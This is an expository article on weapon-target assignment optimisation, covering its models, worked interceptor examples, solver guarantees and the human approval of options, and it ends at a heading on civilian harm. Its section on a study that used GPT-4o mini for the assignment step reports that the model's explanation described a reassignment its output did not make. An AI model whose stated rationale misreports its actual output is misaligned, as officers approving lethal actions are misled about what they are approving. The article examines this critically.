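# Weapon-target assignment algorithms: what they compute, how their options reach approval, and how they are limited

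## What weapon-target assignment computes

Weapon-target assignment (WTA) is the problem of deciding which weapon should engage which target when there are several of each and no shot is certain to succeed. It belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with dividing scarce resources among competing uses. The usual example is air and missile defence, where a ship or an airfield has a limited stock of interceptors and very little time to divide them among many incoming missiles. The same mathematics applies to an attacker with too few munitions for its list of targets.

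*The Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Kline, Hill and Ahner, 2019) dates the research from a six-page article by Alan Manne, *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958). Kline's earlier thesis, *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (2017), traces the idea to a talk that a researcher named Flood gave in 1957. Manne presented the problem as a close relative of the personnel-assignment problem, in which an employer matches workers to jobs. A worker contributes the same amount to a job whoever holds the other jobs, so the employer can add up the contributions. But two interceptors sent at one missile do not achieve twice what one achieves, because the second matters only if the first misses. The total is therefore nonlinear, meaning that it is not a plain sum, and much of Manne's article concerns a linear approximation that comes close to it.

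### The static model

In the simplest version all the weapons fire at once and nobody gets a second try. Number the weapons i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the targets j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The problem is then to

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon i, where each xᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1.

The target value Vⱼ is a number that people or software assign to target j to represent how much its removal matters. For an incoming missile, Kline equates it with the missile's destructive capacity. The success probability pᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that weapon i, fired at target j, stops it, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the target survives that shot. The decision variable xᵢⱼ equals 1 if weapon i is assigned to target j and 0 otherwise. The optimiser can change only the xᵢⱼ values.

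If weapon i is not assigned to target j, the exponent is 0, so the factor (1 − pᵢⱼ)^0 equals 1 and leaves the product unchanged. If it is assigned, the exponent is 1 and the factor is the chance of a miss. Multiplying these factors over all the weapons (Πᵢ) gives the chance that target j survives everything fired at it. Weighting each target's chance of survival by its value and adding over all the targets (Σⱼ) gives the surviving value. This is the objective, the quantity that the optimiser makes as small as it can. The condition that each weapon goes to at most one target is a constraint, and the feasible set is all the assignments that meet every constraint as written.

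Some formulations of the same problem use fewer variables by counting weapons by type instead of one by one. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) defines xᵢⱼ as the number of weapons of type i assigned to target j and requires only that the total assigned of each type not exceed the number available.

Multiplying the chances of a miss is valid only if the shots are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Hosein and Athans (1990) state this assumption explicitly in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*. It is a strong assumption, because two interceptors that follow the same faulty radar track will tend to miss together, and the second then adds much less than the formula implies.

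### Three interceptors, two threats

Suppose a defender has three identical interceptors and faces two incoming threats. (The numbers in this and the other small examples are invented.) The first threat is worth 10, and one interceptor stops it with probability 0.6. The second is worth 6, and one interceptor stops it with probability 0.5. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, treats identical weapons as a separate case because the formula is simpler. With x₁ interceptors on the first threat and x₂ on the second, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.4^x₁ + 6 × 0.5^x₂. A defender who fires all three interceptors can divide them in four ways.

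| On the first threat | On the second threat | Surviving value, first | Surviving value, second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 6 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

Assigning two interceptors to the first threat and one to the second is best because it gives the three largest reductions in surviving value. On the first threat, the first interceptor reduces the surviving value by 6 (from 10 to 4), the second by 2.4 and the third by only 0.96. On the second threat, the reductions are 3, 1.5 and 0.75. The reductions shrink because each new interceptor helps only if the earlier ones miss.

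This also gives a way to find the answer without a table, which is to assign each interceptor in turn to the threat where it removes most. The three interceptors remove 6, then 3, then 2.4. Two go to the first threat and one to the second, leaving 16 − 6 − 3 − 2.4 = 4.6. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) presents an algorithm that Kline likens to this one. Hosein and Athans prove that the one-at-a-time rule always finds the optimum when the weapons are identical and the returns for each target diminish in this way. With mixed weapons the rule is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known fast method is sure to find the best answer every time.

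The surviving value of 4.6 is an average over four possible outcomes, and no single engagement ends with that value. Under the two-and-one assignment, the defender stops both threats with probability 0.42, lets through only the lesser one with probability 0.42, only the greater with probability 0.08, and both with probability 0.08. A defender might reasonably care about something other than the average.

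Suppose that either threat would sink the ship if it arrived. The objective is then to maximize the chance of stopping both, which Norkin also treats. Assigning two interceptors to the first threat and one to the second gives 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42. Assigning one to the first and two to the second gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the best assignment has switched even though the threats and interceptors are the same. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) justify such an objective on the military grounds that partial success is worth little when one surviving missile can be catastrophic.

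The objective can also include the cost of interceptors. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of every weapon used to the surviving value and minimises the sum. If each interceptor costs 2.5 on the same scale as the threats, the best plan fires one at each threat and holds back the third, which would remove only 2.4. Someone has to choose among these objectives beforehand, because the choice can't be derived mathematically, and it can determine which launch ranks first.

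### Destroying targets and protecting assets

The formula above scores the defence by what happens to the missiles, but a defender usually cares about what the missiles are aimed at. Hosein and Athans distinguish target-based problems, which assign values to the incoming weapons, from asset-based problems, which assign values to the ships, airfields or towns under attack. The asset-based objective is to maximise the expected value of the assets that survive. An asset survives only if every missile aimed at it either fails to arrive or fails to destroy it.

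A small example shows the difference between valuing missiles and valuing assets. Two assets are each worth 10, and two missiles are heading for each. Any missile that gets through will destroy its asset. The defender has two interceptors, each with a success probability of 0.6. A target-based model that values each missile at 5 gives an expected surviving missile value of 14 whichever two missiles the defender engages. But if the defender engages one missile bound for each asset, an unopposed missile reaches both assets and both are lost. If the defender instead engages both missiles bound for the same asset, that asset survives with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, for an expected surviving asset value of 3.6. The target-based model gives both plans the same score.

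An asset-based optimiser will often abandon some assets to save others, which the literature calls preferential defence. *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, by Hosein and Athans, works through a case with ten assets of equal value, ten missiles aimed at each, and 200 interceptors with a success probability of 0.7. The algorithm gives thirty interceptors to each of six assets, twenty to a seventh, and none to the remaining three. On average, 5.30 of the ten assets survive. The paper includes population centres among the assets such a defence might cover. Which three assets go undefended makes no difference in the model because all ten have the same value, but if they were population centres, the choice would matter to the people living there.

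Asset-based models need more information than target-based ones, because the defender must know where each missile is going. *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications*, by Asadi Ghanbari, Mohammadnia and colleagues, therefore recommends asset-based models for ballistic missiles and artillery, and target-based models when the defender is not sure what the enemy is aiming at. Target-based models account for the assets only to the extent that the values assigned to the targets reflect them.

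### One salvo or several

Ahuja and colleagues call a problem static when all the weapons engage in a single stage and every input is fixed. In a dynamic problem, the defender fires some weapons, observes the results, and then decides what to do with the rest, a sequence called shoot-look-shoot.

The defender can do better by observing the results of its first shots before firing the rest. In the three-interceptor example, it can fire one at each threat, see what survives, and use the third on whatever is left. With probability 0.3 both threats are gone and the third interceptor is not needed. With probability 0.2 only the first threat remains, and one more shot leaves an expected 4. With probability 0.3 only the second remains, and one more shot leaves an expected 3. With probability 0.2 both remain, and firing the last interceptor at the first threat leaves an expected 4 + 6 = 10. The average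 is 0.8 + 0.9 + 2 = 3.7, compared with 4.6 for the best single salvo. Both plans use the same three interceptors, but this one also requires time for a second shot and a sensor that can tell a hit from a miss.

The problem includes deciding how many weapons to hold back. In one example from Hosein and Athans's paper on the dynamic case, with two assets, two missiles aimed at each and eight interceptors that succeed with probability 0.8, the best plan is to fire four and keep four. Solving a new static problem at every stage is a shortcut, but Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues warn that the best decisions for single stages need not be the best for the whole engagement. A static problem leaves out later stages, so its solution gives no value to weapons saved for them.

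Chen and colleagues study a defence that can fire a fixed number of shots per round and learns the results only when the round is over. They leave out target values and compare three aims: to clear all the threats as quickly as possible, to clear them all by a deadline, and to waste as few shots as possible before the deadline. For the two aims with a deadline, they show that when there are two threats, the best opening round favours the harder one more as the deadline moves further off. They also examine a policy that spreads fire evenly over the surviving threats, regardless of how hard each one is to stop. This policy is optimal for all three aims if the threats are equally hard or if the defence can fire only two shots a round. They recommend it as a sensible choice when the difficulties are unknown, which is useful because success probabilities against a new missile may be little better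 than guesses.

### Where the inputs come from

The static model takes everything except the zeros and ones as input. A survey by Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues describes the sequence in an air-defence system. Sensors detect objects, and software or operators track and identify them. The next steps are threat evaluation, which estimates how dangerous each object is, and a check on which weapons can reach it. Weapon assignment begins only after these steps, and the survey divides it into planning the response, carrying it out and assessing the result. The optimisation is the planning step, so it runs after other people and programs have determined which objects are present and how much each one matters.

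The target values are a product of inference. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, describe threat evaluation as assigning values to detected targets according to their inferred capability and intent to do damage. One of the measurements that can go into such a value is how close the object's path will bring it to the defended asset. Capability one may be able to look up once the type is known. Intent is something that a radar cannot measure, and Johansson, in *Evaluating the performance of TEWA systems*, calls it far from trivial to infer whether a target is hostile at all. (TEWA stands for threat evaluation and weapon allocation.)

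The answer depends heavily on these judgements. If the second threat in the example is worth 10 instead of 6, then two and one leaves 6.6 while one and two leaves 6.5, so the third interceptor is assigned to the second threat instead of the first. This can happen without any difference in the missile's flight, if an analyst or a setting in the threat-evaluation software gives it a higher value.

If the object worth 6 is actually a misidentified airliner, the figures in the table do not change. The optimiser still recommends two and one and still reports 4.6, so it recommends a launch with an even chance of shooting down the airliner. It cannot detect the mistake because identity is not one of its variables. An object enters the formula as a value and a set of probabilities, after whoever put it on the list has decided that it is a target.

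Multiplying a target's value by the probability that it is hostile, so that a value of 6 becomes 3 at a probability of 0.5, helps with priorities but treats a wrong shot as a wasted shot. Target values in the basic model are never negative, so the only loss from destroying a harmless object is the interceptor, and firing one more weapon can never make the total worse. Any reason to hold fire must be added to the model, as a penalty for each weapon used, a penalty for harm, or a constraint that rules out the shot.

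Besides any errors in its estimates, the model leaves out much that a commander would want to know. It has no term for people near a target or under falling debris. It treats each target as either destroyed or untouched. It also has no variable for how the success probabilities were obtained, so it gives a figure from a hundred trials the same weight as one that somebody made up.

### From an assignment to an execution option

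The output of weapon-target assignment, like its input, is simple. Mammadov and colleagues describe their algorithm's output as a table of zeros and ones that matches weapons to targets. To act on it, a crew also needs to know when to fire. Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues treat that as a separate task, scheduling, that a complete plan combines with assignment.

An execution option is the assignment with those gaps filled. It is a machine-made proposal, not an order, and it states which asset would act on which target, when, and at what estimated cost. Software that produces such proposals is a decision support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. The commander may receive several ranked options at once. In the running example, the list might read as follows.

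| Option | Surviving value | Chance of stopping both | Interceptors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at the first threat, one at the second | 4.6 | 0.42 | 0 |
| One at the first, two at the second | 5.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| One at each | 7 | 0.30 | 1 |

Each row has some advantage, and the order of the rows depends on which column the designers chose to sort by. The military calls a plan that links several such steps a course of action (COA).

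Computerised weapon assignment is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, describe air defence as work that operators and computerised systems share. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* describes a system that gives each aircraft a threat value in real time and uses those values to propose possible engagements. In Lötter and van Vuuren's *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence* (2016), the typical user is a fire control officer whom the software helps to match weapons to aerial threats. *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems* notes that many such systems are in use but that it is unclear how to evaluate them.

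With a person in the chain, the steps are detection, tracking, identification, valuation, assignment, display of the option, approval, launch, and a check on whether the shot worked. Approval comes late in this order. An officer who accepts the top row of the table approves a division of interceptors, which is the part the computer handles best. The officer also accepts, mostly without seeing them, the judgments that both objects are hostile, that 10 and 6 are fair values, and that 0.6 and 0.5 are decent estimates. To reject the option for a good reason, the officer may need the information that the earlier steps reduced to a single number.

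### Three meanings of "bounded"

People may call a system of this kind bounded and mean quite different things by it.

They may mean the quality of the solution. For the ten assets, Hosein and Athans proved that no assignment could save more than 5.36, though not that their 5.30 was the best possible result. The difference of 0.06 is the optimality gap, the most by which the solution found could fall short of the best one possible in the model. A gap of zero means that nobody could have divided the interceptors better given these values and probabilities, but it is not evidence that those inputs were right. The recommendation to fire at the misidentified airliner, for example, was exactly optimal for the inputs used.

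They may also mean the assignments that the constraints permit. The basic model's only constraint is that no weapon can be used twice. Ahuja and colleagues mention further conditions that practical versions might add, such as a minimum or maximum number of weapons for a given target, and Norkin adds a ceiling on the chance that a particular target survives. Such conditions usually make the best available plan worse. If the defender insists that the second threat must have no more than a 0.3 chance of getting through, one interceptor is not enough for it (0.5) and two are (0.25), so the two-and-one plan is no longer allowed and the best remaining plan leaves 5.5 instead of 4.6. Constraints are also the natural place for a prohibition, such as a rule never to fire at objects in a civil air corridor. But rules of engagement, the orders that say when and how a force may use weapons, are written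 in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into conditions on xᵢⱼ. The optimiser can still choose an assignment that breaks the rules if those conditions don't exclude it.

The remaining meaning concerns delegated authority, meaning what the system may do without a person's approval. The mathematics does not include this. The same calculation, with the same answer of 4.6, could feed a screen that waits for an officer to press a button, a launcher that fires unless an officer intervenes within some seconds, or a launcher that fires with nobody watching. Wiring, orders and training set the limit on authority, which can be strict or lax regardless of the other two kinds of limit. An officer who must approve every launch may still be working from a list that no constraint has filtered and whose distance from the best possible plan nobody has measured, while a system with a proven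 optimum and a long set of constraints may need no one's permission to fire.

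## What solvers can and cannot guarantee

A proven optimum is harder to get than the small examples suggest. Three identical interceptors can be divided between two threats in only four ways, which are easy to list. Twenty different interceptors can be assigned to twenty threats in 20²⁰ ways, roughly 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need more than three billion years.

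A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. An employer with twenty workers and twenty jobs faces more than 10¹⁸ possible matchings, yet the Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s, finds the best one in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the number of workers. But the algorithm requires every pairing to have a fixed value, which isn't true when weapons share a target. If each target can receive at most one weapon, the values are fixed, and Ahuja and colleagues list this case among those that researchers could already solve exactly.

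Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in *Weapons Allocation Is NP-Complete* (1986) that the general problem is NP-complete. The term applies to yes-or-no questions, and the question here is whether some assignment leaves a surviving value no greater than a given number. Anyone can quickly check a proposed assignment by putting it into the formula, but finding one that meets the limit is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. A fast method for assigning weapons would therefore also yield fast methods for many problems in scheduling, routing and packing. Mathematicians have looked for such a method for half a century without finding one or proving that none exists. Nobody knows a quick way to check that a given plan is the best possible either, which matters when software reports its plan as optimal.

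The result concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a designer can't promise in advance that an exact method will finish in time, although many large problems can be solved quickly. In air defence, the time is short. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, calls a method "real-time" if it finds its answer within the time a missile takes to launch and reach its point of impact. Designers therefore often use a heuristic, which gives a usable answer quickly but doesn't prove that the answer is the best.

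### The greedy rule and its floor

The simplest heuristic is the one-at-a-time rule from the three-interceptor example. It is called greedy because it takes the largest available gain at each step and never revises a choice. This still finds the best assignment when the weapons are identical, but when they differ, an early choice can use up the only weapon effective against another target.

Suppose that two targets are worth 10 each and the defender has one weapon of each of two types, with these success probabilities.

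| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Weapon B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The largest single gain is 8, from firing A at target 1, so the greedy rule starts there. Weapon B can then remove either 1.4 from target 1 (70 percent of the remaining 2) or 1 from target 2, so the rule assigns it to target 1 as well. This plan leaves 0.6 of target 1 and all of target 2, a surviving value of 10.6. The best assignment sends A to target 2 and B to target 1 and leaves 3 + 3 = 6. It requires the defender to accept a gain of 7 from A instead of 8, because B is nearly useless against target 2.

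With mixed weapons, the rule is still guaranteed to remove at least half as much value as the best assignment would. In the example, it removes 9.4 of a possible 14, or 67 percent.

The proof starts with the finished greedy plan and gives every weapon a second shot, at the target the best plan assigns to it. That target was available when the greedy rule assigned the weapon, so the shot it chose removed at least as much as a shot at that target would have. Because returns diminish, the other shots in the greedy plan cannot make the extra shot more useful. Each extra shot therefore adds no more than the same weapon's original shot did, and all the extra shots together add no more than the greedy total. The doubled plan thus removes at most twice the greedy total. It also removes at least as much as the best plan, because it contains every shot in that plan, so the best total is at most twice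 the greedy total.

The greedy rule cannot be guaranteed to achieve more than 50 percent of the best possible result. If two targets are worth 10 each, and weapon A is certain to stop either one while weapon B can stop only target 1, the rule might send A to target 1. B could not then stop target 2, so the assignment would remove 10 out of a possible 20. Mammadov and colleagues mention the same 50 percent guarantee for a method in which aircraft bid greedily for targets in long-range air combat.

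The greedy rule is guaranteed to remove at least half the value that the best plan removes, but a defender mostly worries about the value that gets through. If the incoming missiles are worth 100 in total and the best plan removes 98, a plan that removes only 49 satisfies the guarantee but lets through 51 instead of 2. The proof also depends on diminishing returns, which some objectives lack. If the aim is to maximise the chance of stopping both of two threats, assigning the first interceptor to either one achieves nothing by itself, because the other is still certain to arrive. The greedy rule then has no basis for choosing where to send the first interceptor.

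### Lower bounds and the optimality gap

A guarantee that holds for every possible problem is bound to be loose, so it is more useful to know how good a particular plan is for a particular problem. When Ahuja and colleagues took up the question, no exact method could handle even twenty weapons and twenty targets, so nobody knew how far the existing heuristics fell short. To measure the gap, they computed lower bounds, which are numbers that no assignment can beat.

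One way to get a lower bound is to solve an easier problem, in which every weapon is as good against each target as the best weapon available for that target. In the example, both weapons would then succeed with probability 0.8 against target 1 and 0.7 against target 2. Because the weapons are now identical, the greedy rule solves the easier problem exactly. It assigns one weapon to each target and leaves 2 + 3 = 5. The real weapons are never better than the assumed ones, so no real assignment can leave less than 5.

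With a lower bound of 5, the greedy plan, which leaves 10.6, has an optimality gap of 5.6. The plan that leaves 6 is optimal, but it still has a gap of 1 because the bound is too low to prove it. A gap can shrink when someone finds either a better plan or a higher bound.

Branch and bound can close the gap completely. It splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose lower bound is worse than the result of a plan already found. Here that plan leaves 6. If A goes to target 1, even the best use of B leaves 10.6, so the algorithm discards that case. If A goes to target 2, the best use of B leaves 6. Neither case can leave less than 6, so the plan is proven optimal. With two weapons this saves almost no work, but in a large problem a single discarded case may contain billions of assignments. The running time depends mostly on how close each case's lower bound is to the best result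 possible in that case.

Ahuja and colleagues built better bounds in two ways. One treats each target as a row of slots for its first weapon, its second and so on. The value a weapon removes in the first slot is known exactly. In later slots it depends on which weapons came before, so the method assumes the earlier ones were the least effective available, which overstates what the later weapon removes. The problem then becomes finding the flow through a network with the best total value, which fast algorithms can solve. In the example this bound is exactly 6, which proves the plan optimal without branching.

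The other way to find a bound uses logarithms. Two shots that each fail half the time leave a target with a survival chance of 0.25, or 2⁻². Each shot lowers the exponent by 1, so the product of chances becomes a sum. One nonlinear curve remains for each target, and the method replaces it with straight lines that touch it from below. A linear solver can then find a bound. Allowing fractions of a weapon is faster, while requiring whole weapons gives a more accurate bound. The next table gives the percentage gap between each bound and the true optimum.

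| Weapons | Targets | Lines, fractions allowed | Lines, whole weapons | Network flow | Best weapon everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.63 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 11.01 |
| 40 | 10 | 14.79 | 2.12 | 42.41 | 46.89 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.83 | 0.11 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| 40 | 80 | 21.69 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The network bound is excellent when weapons are scarce, because most targets get at most one weapon and the network's slots for second and third weapons hardly matter. It is poor with four weapons per target. The bound with straight lines and whole weapons is good at all ratios of weapons to targets but takes longer to compute.

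These differences also affect how long it takes to prove that a solution is optimal. With the whole-weapon bound, branch and bound took 58,477 seconds, or about sixteen hours, to do this for a problem with 80 weapons and 80 targets on a desktop computer of the time. A problem with 80 weapons and 160 targets took about an hour with the same bound, but only 0.062 seconds with the network bound, which required no branching. A problem with 40 weapons and 10 targets took over five minutes. A commander's staff therefore could not judge how long a proof would take from the number of missiles on the screen.

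### Fast answers with a small gap

For speed, Ahuja and colleagues used neighbourhood search, which does not prove that its plan is optimal. It starts from a reasonable plan and keeps making changes that improve it. A simple change is to move one weapon. In the example, moving A from target 1 to target 2 turns the greedy plan of 10.6 into the optimal plan of 6. Their version also looks for cycles, in which each weapon takes over the next one's target and the last takes over the first's. These exchanges can help when no single move or swap does.

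There are too many cycles to try one by one, so the method builds a graph in which each arrow represents one weapon displacing another and is labelled with the resulting change in surviving value. A cycle improves the plan if its labels add up to less than zero. The algorithm looks for such cycles through two targets, then three, and so on up to eight, and stops when it finds no more. The final plan is locally optimal, meaning the search can find no exchange that would improve it, but a very different plan might still be better.

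Starting from a plan built with the network model, the search took 1.1 seconds for 200 weapons and 200 targets and ended with a gap of 0.0008 percent. The largest gap in the published results was 0.0059 percent, for 200 weapons and 100 targets. The phrase "within a few seconds" in the published abstract applies only to the heuristic, but a hasty reader could connect it with the problems of "up to 80 weapons and 80 targets" mentioned in the same sentence. Ahuja and colleagues needed sixteen hours to prove optimality.

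The 2003 working paper concludes that weapon-target assignment is now "a well-solved problem". That is fair for the problems tested, but they were randomly generated because real data are classified. The researchers drew target values between 25 and 100 and success probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, so every weapon was fairly good against every target. A real defence has interceptors that can't reach some threats at all, and the example's weapon with a 0.1 probability of success is well outside the tested range. Kline later used the same ranges in his tests, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm that the methods work outside those ranges.

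His dissertation shows that a little more computing time can produce better plans. One of his methods, a greedy heuristic related to the Hungarian algorithm, handled 40 weapons and 10 targets in 0.002 seconds, with an average gap of 11.3 percent. He then added a step that forbids some of the choices in the finished plan and runs the heuristic again. In the example, forbidding A from firing at target 1 is enough, because the greedy rule then sends A to target 2 and B to target 1. Forbidding up to two choices at a time reduced the average gap to 4.7 percent and took 1.6 seconds. With 80 weapons and 160 targets, the same procedure took more than a minute, which could be too long.

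### Exact methods for larger problems

Exact methods have since improved. By 2022 a technique called branch-and-adjust, which also approximates the curves with straight lines from below, could handle up to 1,500 weapons and 1,000 targets, with optimality gaps of at most 2 percent after two hours. *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop and solves exactly, in seconds, problems that used to take hours.

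Branch-price-and-cut removes the nonlinearity by working with whole groups of weapons. For each target, one can calculate beforehand what every possible group would leave.

| Weapons sent | Left of target 1 | Left of target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The task is now to pick one entry for each target so that no weapon appears twice and the total is as small as possible. The total is a plain sum, since each entry already accounts for how the weapons in a group combine. Picking B for target 1 and A for target 2 gives a total of 6.

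The drawback is the size of the table, since 80 weapons can form 2⁸⁰ possible groups for each target, about 10²⁴. The method therefore never writes out most of the table. It starts with a few groups and repeatedly solves a smaller problem, called the pricing problem, to find others that could lower the total. Added conditions, called cuts, exclude solutions that mix fractions of groups, and branching settles whatever is still undecided. The 1986 proof still holds. The results show that the test problems were easier than the worst cases, or at least that the new method makes them so.

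Even a reported optimum may need checking. Kline tested BARON, a commercial solver designed to find global optima, on thirty random problems of each size. He found no errors in its answers for problems with up to 10 weapons and 20 targets. With 80 weapons and 40 targets, 29 of the 30 solutions that it reported as optimal were not, and on average they were 11.7 percent worse than solutions that Kline got by rewriting the objective with logarithms. He attributes the errors to the solver's loose approximation of the original form of the problem. With the rewritten form, the solver did not finish problems of that size within the half hour he allowed.

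Kline could expose the false optima because a better plan disproves a claim of optimality. An operator who has only the solver's output sees a gap of zero whether or not the plan is optimal. If people will rely on a system, it makes sense to run at least two different methods on the same test problems before trusting the gap it reports.

### Holding interceptors for a second wave

The methods so far deal with a single salvo. Kline also treats a version of the dynamic problem in which the defender knows the first wave exactly but has only a probability distribution for the second. The goal is to minimise the surviving value from the first wave plus the expected surviving value from the second, assuming the defender makes the best use of its remaining interceptors.

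A small example shows where the value of a reserve comes from. Suppose one threat worth 10 is approaching, and there is an even chance that another like it will come later. The defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.6 probability of success.

| Fired now | Held | Left from first wave | Expected left from second wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 5 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 |
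| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.32 | 10.32 |

Firing two interceptors and holding one is best, but a static solver would fire all three. The third interceptor would remove only 0.96 if fired now, whereas holding it gives an even chance of removing 6, an average of 3.

With several types of interceptor and many possible second waves, nobody can fill in such a table directly. Doing so would require solving a hard assignment problem for every combination of reserve and second wave. Approximate dynamic programming replaces the full calculation with estimates that improve through simulation. Kline uses the Concave Adaptive Value Estimation (CAVE) algorithm. "Concave" refers to the assumption that each additional interceptor held is worth no more than the one before.

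The algorithm starts with a guess at the value of holding one, two, three or more interceptors of each type in reserve. It then assigns all the weapons with a fast heuristic that treats the reserve as one more target. Next it draws a random second wave and calculates how much better the defence would do with one more interceptor of each type in reserve, and how much worse with one fewer. It blends these results into the old estimates and repeats the process until the estimates settle or it reaches a set number of rounds.

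In the small case, suppose the initial estimate for the first held interceptor is 2. The first simulated future contains a threat, so the interceptor removes 6. The algorithm gives this result a weight of one half, which raises the estimate to 4. The next future contains no threat, so the interceptor is worth nothing. This result gets a weight of one third, which lowers the estimate to about 2.7. As the weights shrink, the estimate settles near the true average of 3.

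Whether the final plan is guaranteed to be optimal depends on the weapons. Ahner and Parson proved in 2015 that a procedure of this kind finds the optimal reserve when all weapons have the same chance of success against any given target. Kline's algorithm has no such guarantee for mixed weapons. He proves that, with two types of weapon, it would reach the optimum if its assignment step were always optimal, but that step is a heuristic because no fast exact method is known.

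He also computes the true optimum for small problems to measure the shortfall, taking the targets one at a time and tracking which weapons remain. This soon becomes unmanageable, because two weapons of each of five types allow 243 possible decisions about the first target alone.

The distribution of second waves is another assumption, and may be the weakest. In Kline's experiments, the later targets are drawn at random from the same types as the first wave. But a real enemy chooses its second wave, and may choose it because the defender has just used up the interceptors that would have stopped it. A plan that is optimal on average over random waves does not protect against that.

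### A language model in place of the solver

Some researchers have tried leaving out the explicit objective. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, gave the assignment step to a large language model, GPT-4o mini. They argue that conventional solvers need someone to set weights for distance, speed, threat level and asset priority, and that these weights are brittle and depend on the scenario. A language model can take in the same information without fixed weights.

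The test was a single simulated scenario in two dimensions, with ten interceptors, ten targets flying without evasive manoeuvres, and three protected assets. At regular intervals the program sent the model a prompt with the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels, priorities and previous assignment. The model had to reply with a list of target numbers, one for each interceptor. Each reply took one to two seconds. A conventional guidance law steered the interceptors between replies, and they intercepted all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds.

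Autenrieb and Ostermann compared the model with three conventional approaches: the Hungarian algorithm, mixed-integer linear programming and an auction method. They describe performance as "similar or comparable" but give no figures. It would be hard to conclude much from the similarity anyway, because the opening assignment came from either the Hungarian algorithm or a random draw, and the prompt told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly advantageous. If the run began with the Hungarian solution, a model that copied its input every time would have looked just as good in a scenario like this one. A useful test would start from bad assignments to see whether the model repairs them, and would include targets that change course.

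The baselines also solve an easier problem than the one Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved hard. They add up a separate cost for each pairing of interceptor and target, as in the personnel problem, and leave out the chance that an interceptor misses. For ten interceptors and ten targets under those assumptions, the Hungarian algorithm already finds a provably optimal assignment for whatever costs someone enters.

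The program did check that the model's output was a correctly formatted list, that each interceptor had exactly one target and, where there were enough interceptors, that every target had at least one. It queried the model again after a malformed reply and fell back on a conventional solver after repeated failures. These checks make it likely that the assignment can be carried out. However, the program changes any target number outside the permitted range to one inside it, so a meaningless number can become a valid target that the model did not output. Rejecting the reply would be safer.

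No check measured how good the assignment was. A lower bound requires an objective function, and the method's main claimed advantage is that it has none. Scoring the replies with a formula afterwards would require choosing the weights that the language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Autenrieb and Ostermann also describe the system as more interpretable than conventional optimisation, because the model can add a short explanation. Their own example gives reason to doubt this. According to the explanation in the sample reply, interceptors 4 and 8 have been reassigned to deal with the most urgent threat, but the reply's list of targets is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. An officer who read only the explanation would approve a change that wasn't there. The format checks would pass this reply, since they test only the list.

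### What a gap of zero leaves open

A proof of optimality covers only the model, so wrong inputs can leave a proven optimum worse than the greedy plan. In the example with weapons A and B, the optimal plan sends A to target 2 because the table lists a 0.7 chance of success there. If the real chance is 0.2, perhaps because the target carries an unknown decoy, the plan leaves a surviving value of 11 instead of 6. The greedy plan, with both weapons on target 1, would have left 10.6. The solver would still report a surviving value of 6 and a gap of zero for the optimal plan.

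Much smaller errors matter too. If A's chance against target 2 is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the surviving value rises from 6 to 7, or about 17 percent. The largest gap that Ahuja and colleagues reported for their neighbourhood search was 0.0059 percent. Success probabilities are rarely known to within a tenth, let alone accurately enough for such gaps to matter. A defender with time and money to invest will therefore usually gain more from better estimates than from a better solver.

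A missing constraint can lead the solver to recommend a forbidden plan even when every number in the model is right. Suppose the rules of engagement prohibit firing A at target 2 because the shot would cross a civil air corridor, but nobody has entered the prohibition. The solver recommends that shot and proves that no plan is better. Once someone adds the condition that A may not be assigned to target 2, the best permitted plan leaves a surviving value of 10.6, which is 4.6 more than under the forbidden plan. Until the rule is in the model, the solver will therefore rank the forbidden plan above the permitted one.

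## A limit on civilian harm, written four ways

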